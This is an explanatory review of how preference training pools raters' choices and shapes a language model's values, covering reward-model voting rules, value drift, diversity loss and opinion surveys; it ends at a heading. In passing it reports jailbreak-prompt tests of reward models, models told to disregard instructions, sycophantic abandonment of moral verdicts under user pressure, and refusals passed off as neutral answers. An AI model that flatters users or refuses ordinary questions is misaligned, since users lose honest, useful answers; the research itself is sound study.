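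Finally, researchers need to rule out copying. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models strongly favoured whichever of two currencies people had chosen, even when that choice implied no real preference. They favoured it about as strongly as when people did have a preference, though less so as copying became more costly. A model could acquire stable moral preferences in the same way, by repeating what people usually choose without learning why they choose it.

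Such copying would be harder on questions that people have rarely discussed. For example, researchers could ask a model whether two copies of the same mind should have one vote or two, then check whether its answer follows from its views on equality and on what makes someone a person.

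## What happens when conflicting preferences are pooled into one reward

An assistant's values also depend on the people who compare its answers during preference training. Developers usually pool the choices of many raters into one reward model. If the raters disagree, the way their choices are pooled determines which preferences the reward model favors, even if nobody has considered how to resolve the disagreement.

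### One scale for everyone

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, they choose it 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

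The formula has no term for the rater. It treats thousands of people as one person who judges answers on a single scale and sometimes makes mistakes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two answers about abortion. The fitted gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose that answer six times in ten. Indifferent raters would hardly mind getting the other answer, but in a divided population, the 40% who preferred it might find the winning answer repugnant.

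*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data. The rater's identity is one example, and the rater's instructions can be another. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged which answer was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves together has no record of which question the rater was answering.

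### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when preferences depend on hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking answers by score produces the same order as ranking them by wins. It traces the central step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. When training raises an answer's score slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the difference between the wins the formula predicts for that answer and its actual wins. At the minimum this difference is zero, so every answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also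 have more actual wins.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether to baptise a baby. Answer X encourages it, answer Y sets out considerations on both sides, and answer Z declines to discuss religion. 60% of raters rank X over Y over Z. The other 40% rank Y over Z over X, because they would rather get no advice than a sermon. X beats each rival by 60 to 40. But the Borda scores, adding up each answer's share of the vote against its two rivals, are:

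- X: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- Y: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- Z: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

Y wins. If raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z, and they reproduce each answer's total but get every single contest wrong:

| Contest | Raters who choose the first answer | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% | 42% |
| X against Z | 60% | 78% |
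| Y against Z | 100% | 82% |

This outcome is not absurd, since nobody ranks Y last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones that a narrow majority prefers. A classic complaint is that it also favours bland answers.

If Z is removed, X beats Y by 60 to 40, although no rater has changed their mind about either. This reversal is harder to defend. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) makes the same point with five people choosing between colours. The frequency of Z also matters. If X and Y turn up equally often, Y gets the higher reward only when Z makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison. The "average" that the reward model learns therefore depends on which answers raters compared, as well as on what they value. Raters with identical opinions would produce one reward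 model if the chatbot often refused to discuss religion and a different one if it rarely did.

Near-copies of an answer can have the same effect, and language models produce many of them. If Z appears in five wordings, it may pass the one-fifth threshold even though nobody wants it more. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but somebody still has to decide when two answers count as close.

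The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Practice differs in ways that can change the winner. Many developers first reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a single majority label. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many contests an answer wins. X wins both of its contests, so it would come first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF also respects majorities if only one person labels each pair.

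A real reward model also has to score answers it has never seen, so it can't adjust each score separately. As Halpern and colleagues explain, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a simple linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them, which the Borda count never does. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters, and it may get the unanimous one wrong to fit others better.

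### When the majority cares less

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from hearing about the grants and the other 20% each gain 20, mentioning them benefits users by 3.2 units on average. But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning them, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

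Pooling ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as it might if raters were equally careless about all of them. Moral disagreement seldom meets this condition, because people differ far more about some answers than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can reliably recover the order of average benefits from anonymous comparisons alone.

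It isn't clear that developers should want to recover the average benefit, because averaging gives more influence to people with stronger feelings. This helps a student who needs a grant, but it also helps a fanatic. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Arrow's theorem

Economists and political theorists study such problems in social choice theory. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking. If everybody prefers A to B, the rule should rank A higher. Its ranking of A and B should also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions. The Borda count breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives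 in the baptism example, because the presence of Z changes the order of X and Y.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much the choice of rule can matter with an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count picks C, instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A, and ranked pairs picks B. In head-to-head votes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so whichever option wins, a majority of voters prefer one of the others.

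Pooling can still work despite Arrow's theorem, as elections do. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule for combining rankings has to relax independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that many reasonable rules do. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the theorem's formal conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, because Arrow dealt with rankings of separate options and RLHF uses continuous rewards. In practice, developers who pool preferences have chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make that choice openly, for example by having a jury rank the answers and combining its rankings under a stated rule before training. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers training formulas that imitate other voting rules, including Copeland's.

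Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% who favour baptism falsely ranked the refusal above the balanced answer, the scores would be 1.2 for X, 1.0 for Z and 0.8 for Y, and X would win. Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards such tactics, though some are harder to exploit than others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that nearly removes the incentive to rank falsely by taking a median of separately fitted rewards.

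### How much average benefit pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity called distortion. They take the highest average benefit any assistant could give its users and divide it by the average benefit the trained assistant gives. A method's distortion is this ratio in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users could get only a third of the benefit they might have had.

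They assume that every person has their own scale, on which each answer is worth between 0 and 1, and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap multiplied by a number β. A higher β means more reliable choices. If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

even with unlimited raters. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues proved a ceiling equal to the square of this number, provided that training can move the assistant as far as it likes from the model it started as.

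| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Ceiling for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable raters make things worse because their choices give less information about how strongly they prefer an answer. People slip more often when they care less, so someone who always picks the answer they like better never reveals how much better they like it.

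The proof of the lower limit uses a population whose comparisons don't show which answer is best. Suppose β is 5, a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, and everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A and the majority leans slightly against it, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Yet its average benefit is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other answer.

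RLHF does much worse when developers limit how far the assistant can move from its starting point, as they normally do. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it is unbounded. The reward model fits the pairs that raters saw most often and fits the rest poorly. If the assistant can rarely produce the commonly compared answers, it has to choose between answers whose rewards are badly wrong. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

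These are worst cases for a single question, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. The measure also assumes that one person's 0.5 means as much as another's, which is both a moral and a technical assumption.

### Learning a spread of rewards

A reward model can record that people disagree about an answer. In distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each answer a range of possible scores, either as a bell curve or a list of probabilities. An answer that some raters love and others hate gets a wide range. Developers can then train the assistant on the low end of the range instead of the average, so that it avoids answers that do badly by some people's standards.

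Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They showed reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. The version with a list of probabilities preferred it 13.4% of the time when they scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range, and was only two points less accurate in judging helpfulness. When they used the average instead, the same model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. On moral questions, that caution would favour Y in the baptism example, but it would also penalise a true answer that a minority of raters detested.

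Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons can't determine how wide these ranges are, because doubling every average score and standard deviation in a bell-curve model leaves its predictions unchanged. They solve this with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it meets a low threshold and whether it meets a high one. Their method improved results on four datasets where raters disagree. But they took the labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so those models' values also influence the training.

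### Separate rewards for separate groups

Another remedy is to stop pooling people who want different things. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single reward can serve a minority badly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and trained one reward model on the mixture. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

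The method finds the groups without labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. After four rounds, it had sorted all the simulated raters correctly. Real people are unlikely to divide so neatly. Developers also have to decide how many groups to look for.

Sorting people into groups also requires more than one choice from each person. A single comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, but two can be enough under fairly mild conditions, according to Halpern and colleagues. *MoPLEx* (Li, 2026) uses rankings of several answers. Even these may not reveal the groups if the number of groups is more than half the number of answers in each ranking, so Li lengthens the rankings with generated comparisons. This improved ranking accuracy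 by an average of 15.2% over simpler models.

People also belong to many groups. Someone may be a nurse, a Catholic and a grandmother, and 20 such groups allow more than a million combinations, far too many to train for separately. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, showed how to achieve the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at the same time, using one comparison from each person. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under the theoretically best method that ignores groups, described below. Their method requires knowing each user's groups, both in training and in use.

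With separate rewards, the assistant would give the 60% an answer that encourages baptism and the 40% the balanced answer. That seems fine for questions about coffee and perhaps for those about baptism. It is less attractive when the answer affects somebody else, as when a user asks how strictly to punish a child. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that personalised assistants reinforce what their users already believe.

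### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers who learn a separate reward for each group still have to combine them to train a single assistant. At each training step, Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the assistant to raise it. In one test, GPT-4 compared the assistant's answers with the original model's, judging them by each group's preferences. The assistant's answers won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. An assistant trained on a single reward, with one group ten times the size of the other, won 55.1% of the time for the majority and 45.1% for the minority.

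Some of the preferences in these experiments were easy to reconcile. In an earlier test with a small model, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. An answer about abortion can't satisfy both sides. In the baptism example, if each place in a rater's ranking is worth one point, the method would give Y two-thirds of the time and X one-third of the time, and both groups would have the same average score.

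The method ignores the size of the groups, so a tiny group that dislikes almost everything could determine the assistant's behaviour. It also has to compare one group's reward with another's, but preference comparisons within each group don't put those rewards on a common scale.

### Training against a rival

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. It trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then treats training as a game between two assistants, in which each is trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, no rival can win more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this approximates maximal lotteries, a voting rule that may choose between options at random.

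In the baptism example, the assistant would always give X, which beats both other answers, and removing Z would make no difference. If majority preferences form a cycle, as in Conitzer and colleagues' example, no answer beats all the others, and the assistant varies its answers instead of arbitrarily favouring one. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, even when developers limit how much training can change the assistant.

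Training is harder because finding an equilibrium is a more delicate problem than maximising a score (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026) and because the method depends on costly new comparisons (*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, 2026). Near-copies of an answer can still affect the result, according to Halpern and colleagues. The 40% of parents who like X least would also get X every time, even though everyone prefers the balanced answer to a refusal and nobody ranks the balanced answer last.

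## When training fixes a model's values and how the range narrows

The rule for pooling raters' choices matters only to the extent that preference training changes the values a model expresses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that preference training on popular datasets usually changes those values little, because supervised fine-tuning has already set them.

### Measuring stances during training

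Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, from PRISM, a collection of prompts about values by people from 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model answered all 550 questions five times in its own words. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to measure the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

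The SFT data was either WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 tasks and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

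The models copied the stances in their training data. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. Nobody compiled either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the "neutrality" was therefore refusal to answer, which the new model learned from GPT-3.5.

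The researchers then applied preference training with two popular datasets and three methods: PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that does not compare the assistant with its starting point. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13 in the comparison they report. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27, so their summary that preference training causes "minimal to no" drift is a little too strong.

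In most pairs in these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values and differ in length, tone or style. A rater who picks the tidier of two neutral answers about abortion gives the model no information about which view to favor.

To widen the gap, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some assistants to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. For the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat, the probability of the preferred stance changed as follows:

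| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO can overturn what SFT taught. Bhatia and colleagues describe it as strengthening stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifting it towards others, but on abortion it made this mostly neutral model almost entirely opposed. PPO had so little effect because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Even so, PPO raised opposition to abortion by 0.35 after SFT on Alpaca, though the paper prints identical figures for the Llama and Qwen models there, so at least one set is probably a mistake. Ordinary preference training therefore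 has a small effect mostly because of the data it uses.

A test on much larger models also points to the early stages. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash SFT but no reinforcement learning. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of cheating, unsafe answers and alignment dilemmas. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models. The tests measured safety rather than moral opinion, and the results don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT.

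### What survives from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that value differences from pretraining can remain after preference training. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

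The Llama-based models generally ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "friends", lower. Even so, the Llama-based models' ten highest-ranked words included more about communion than agency on average. Christian and colleagues found the same difference between Llama and Gemma in the word probabilities of the pretrained models.

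They then trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed in the first third of training and then persisted. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which still did not close the gap between either model and Qwen. Two reward models from another team, trained by a method that preserves more of the original model, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

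Other research supports this. Ceron and colleagues found that models' political stances already closely matched their training corpus before SFT. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the effects of pretraining on text about AI persisted after models received the same post-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that assistants quickly move back towards their pretraining distribution when fine-tuned against their post-training.

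These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bhatia and colleagues measured how far SFT moves a model, while Christian and colleagues measured how much of the difference between models remains afterward. Suppose two base models give neutral answers about immigration 20% and 40% of the time, and the same SFT raises these figures to 65% and 75%. Each model has moved by more than the original 20-point difference between them, yet half of that difference remains.

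Bhatia and colleagues call SFT the main influence on a model's final values, but they left pretraining out of their study, so their evidence supports this only for the stages of post-training. Christian and colleagues began their training experiments with versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so some of the lasting difference could come from those companies' choices.

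Post-training can also change which values a model expresses without removing the others. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called access to abortion "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained version, the assistant, gave balanced summaries of both subjects. The spread of the model's internal scores along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets shrank more than fourfold. But the direction was still there, and amplifying it could make the assistant partisan again. Tam found this direction in the assistant, so the base model's scores on it are harder to interpret.

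### Which stage can undo another

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily later training replaces earlier values. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on answers to survey questions that divide most Democrats from most Republicans, with the share of Democratic answers ranging from 0% to 100%. Then they trained the resulting models again with different shares. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix made every model balanced, whatever its earlier leaning. DPO on an even mix left the models close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model needed DPO on a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced.

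Two models with the same final leaning can also differ in how firmly they hold it. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard their instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had leaned Democratic throughout switched on 14% of the relevant questions, while those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39%.

How firmly an assistant holds its moral verdicts depends on the whole sequence of post-training stages. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared which moral verdicts assistants built from the same base model abandoned under pressure from a user. The best predictor of the verdicts an assistant would abandon was its own DPO checkpoint, a copy saved just after that stage. Another assistant from the same base was a much poorer predictor, and the base model was the poorest.

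### Why a small majority becomes a large one

In the usual form of RLHF, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model after SFT. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result. Each answer y gets a probability proportional to

P(y in the reference model) × exp(k × r(y))

where r(y) is the reward and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the fitted gap in reward is ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5 to the power k.

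| k | Probability of the preferred answer if it started at 50% | If it started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Bhatia and colleagues' standard settings correspond to a k of 10 for DPO and 20 for PPO. Training at these settings pushes a 60/40 split towards near-unanimity, though it can stop well short of the ideal result, as their PPO runs did. The reward model may describe the raters' disagreement accurately, but the variety disappears when training maximises the score.

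The penalty for moving away from the reference model slows this down, but it also preserves that model's biases. If raters are evenly split between two answers, both get the same reward, and if the reference model favours one by 80 to 20, the trained model will keep that split however weak the penalty is. When the reference model and the raters share a majority view, the formula counts that majority twice. If the view has 60% support in each and k is 1, the trained model will favour it 69% of the time.

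Raters' preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, narrows the range further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to favour answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Collecting more ratings does not help, because new raters have the same bias.

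Suppose the bias toward familiar text adds a × ln P(y) to an answer's reward, where P(y) is the answer's probability in the reference model and a is the strength of the bias. Under the formula, training then raises that probability to the power 1 + ka, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If ka is 1, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16, as it would at a temperature of 0.5, but the change is now in the model's weights. The research concerns conventional text rather than conventional morals, though a common opinion will often be expressed in more familiar words than a rare one.

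Liu and colleagues found that SFT exaggerated the majority opinion on questions covered by the training data, even though SFT has no reward to maximise. If it had matched frequencies, it would have kept a 70/30 split. The exaggeration appeared even when they counted the full probabilities of the answers instead of only the most likely one. Models trained with DPO as the last stage also exaggerated the majority strongly. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers with each other. When the models learned to reason before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. Frequency matching is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of opinions.

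### How much variety one model loses

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On 15 kinds of task, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
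|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7% | 93% |

Think learned from the step-by-step reasoning of only two other models. Instruct started from Think's SFT version and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The breadth of the data seems to matter as much as the method. Turning off Think's reasoning while it answered restored none of the variety.

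The loss was especially large on questions about values. On PRISM prompts, Think lost 78% of its variety. Its answers still tended to contradict one another, which could mean that it expressed several positions or was just incoherent. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less.

Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes. Judges preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although those two models' stories were much more alike. But a minority view about euthanasia is not a mistake, unlike a wrong answer in arithmetic, which is easy to recognise as one.

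Larger models may lose more variety in post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that variety fell with model size, but only after post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that newer base models resembled people more closely in psychological experiments than older ones did, but that post-training removed more of the resemblance in newer models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can leave answers too varied as well as too uniform, so the loss of variety is not inevitable.

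A narrow default would matter less if users could still get other views by asking. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to take one side on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon took that side almost every time, even on topics left out of the training. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view, and rarely because they refused. Practice at recognising the views restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. Commercial training is much less one-sided, so the loss there is probably smaller.

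### Whether different models give the same answers

Users could make up for one model's narrow range by consulting several, if the models differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that they differ surprisingly little. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers to each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

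Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The lowest similarity between models in the original study is therefore about what one would expect from answers that express different ideas.

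This criticism doesn't account for all of the effect. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But neither study asked people for metaphors, so it is unclear how much more repetitive the models are than a group of human writers, and neither study measured moral positions.

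Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and machine-written training text as possible causes. Liu and colleagues found one way values could spread through such text. They took models with a political, religious or educational leaning, had them answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired some of the leaning, although the questions were not about opinions. A company that trains its model on mathematics exercises written by a rival's model could import some of the rival model's values.

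### Getting the variety back

The easiest way to get more varied answers from a model is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety, though Jiang and colleagues point out that such methods leave it to users to do this.

Verbalized sampling is a more systematic version, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). This makes use of assistants' ability to describe distributions that they can't sample from themselves. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when every option should have been equally likely, models chose the same one in more than 94% of attempts.

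The method depends on the model's stated probabilities, so a model that underestimates how many people oppose assisted dying will pick their view too rarely. It also seems to need a capable model. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), it removed only 12% of the excess sampling error of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. No other method without training removed more than 19%, while training the model to reduce this error removed 36%. Earlier work had found that verbalized sampling helped larger models more.

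Developers could instead avoid the stages that narrow the range, but they would lose much of the benefit of those stages. RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety, but its versions solved only 49% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Its stories were no better than the base model's. Broader SFT data reduces quality less, but developers have to find sources that really differ.

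Dierking and colleagues propose that developers decide how often each perspective should appear, then train the assistant to maximise reward while staying close to those shares. In theory, this changes only the balance between perspectives, and within each one the assistant chooses answers as it would under RLHF. Another language model has to judge which perspective an answer expresses, so its errors affect the balance. In their experiments, the method raised reward on one dimension while moving the assistant's stances on another closer to the target. But each user still gets only one answer at a time, so two neighbours who ask whether to move an elderly parent into a care home might get opposite advice by chance.

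## Whose values finished models express

When an assistant gives most users the same answer to a disputed question, that answer will suit some of them better than others. To find out whose views a model's answers resemble, researchers usually give it the same questionnaires that pollsters give people.

### How to compare a model with a population

Pollsters record what share of a country or group chose each answer to a survey question. Researchers can get matching shares for a model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, asking it the question many times and counting its answers, or asking it to state percentages. They then measure the distance between the two sets of shares.

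Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, where moving everyone by one option counts as 1. The score for a question with N options is

score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

and the average over all questions measures how closely the model matches the group. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" to a question whose four options run down to "not at all". A model that always gives the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used the Jensen–Shannon distance instead, which ignores the order of the options and would give both models 0.

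A model can score high for a group without agreeing with it. If two countries both answer yes to a question, one by 60 to 40 and the other by 90 to 10, a model that answers at random scores 0.9 for the first country and 0.6 for the second. A model that always answers yes scores 0.6 and 0.9. The scores differ because one country is more divided than the other. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this problem is common, and that models tend to look most like the groups that spread their answers most evenly over the options.

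### The first results, from 2023

Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that Pew had asked Americans on subjects from abortion to automation. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it. Each of the 60 groups resembled the public more than any of the models did.

The table gives some of the scores for an OpenAI base model and for a later OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF.

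| Group of Americans | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (after RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and to people on low incomes, while the later model was closest to liberals and to people on high incomes. The later model was also further from everybody, partly because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. To allow for this, Santurkar and colleagues also compared it with each group's most common opinions, and found that it matched those of liberals and moderates. It exaggerated Democratic opinion by giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, but it was closer to conservatives on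 religion.

Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even so, its answers could be far more one-sided than those of Americans. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, it assigned the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

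When Durmus and colleagues asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers moved closer to that country's overall, but they often overshot. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 74% when asked how a Russian would respond.

### How newer models score

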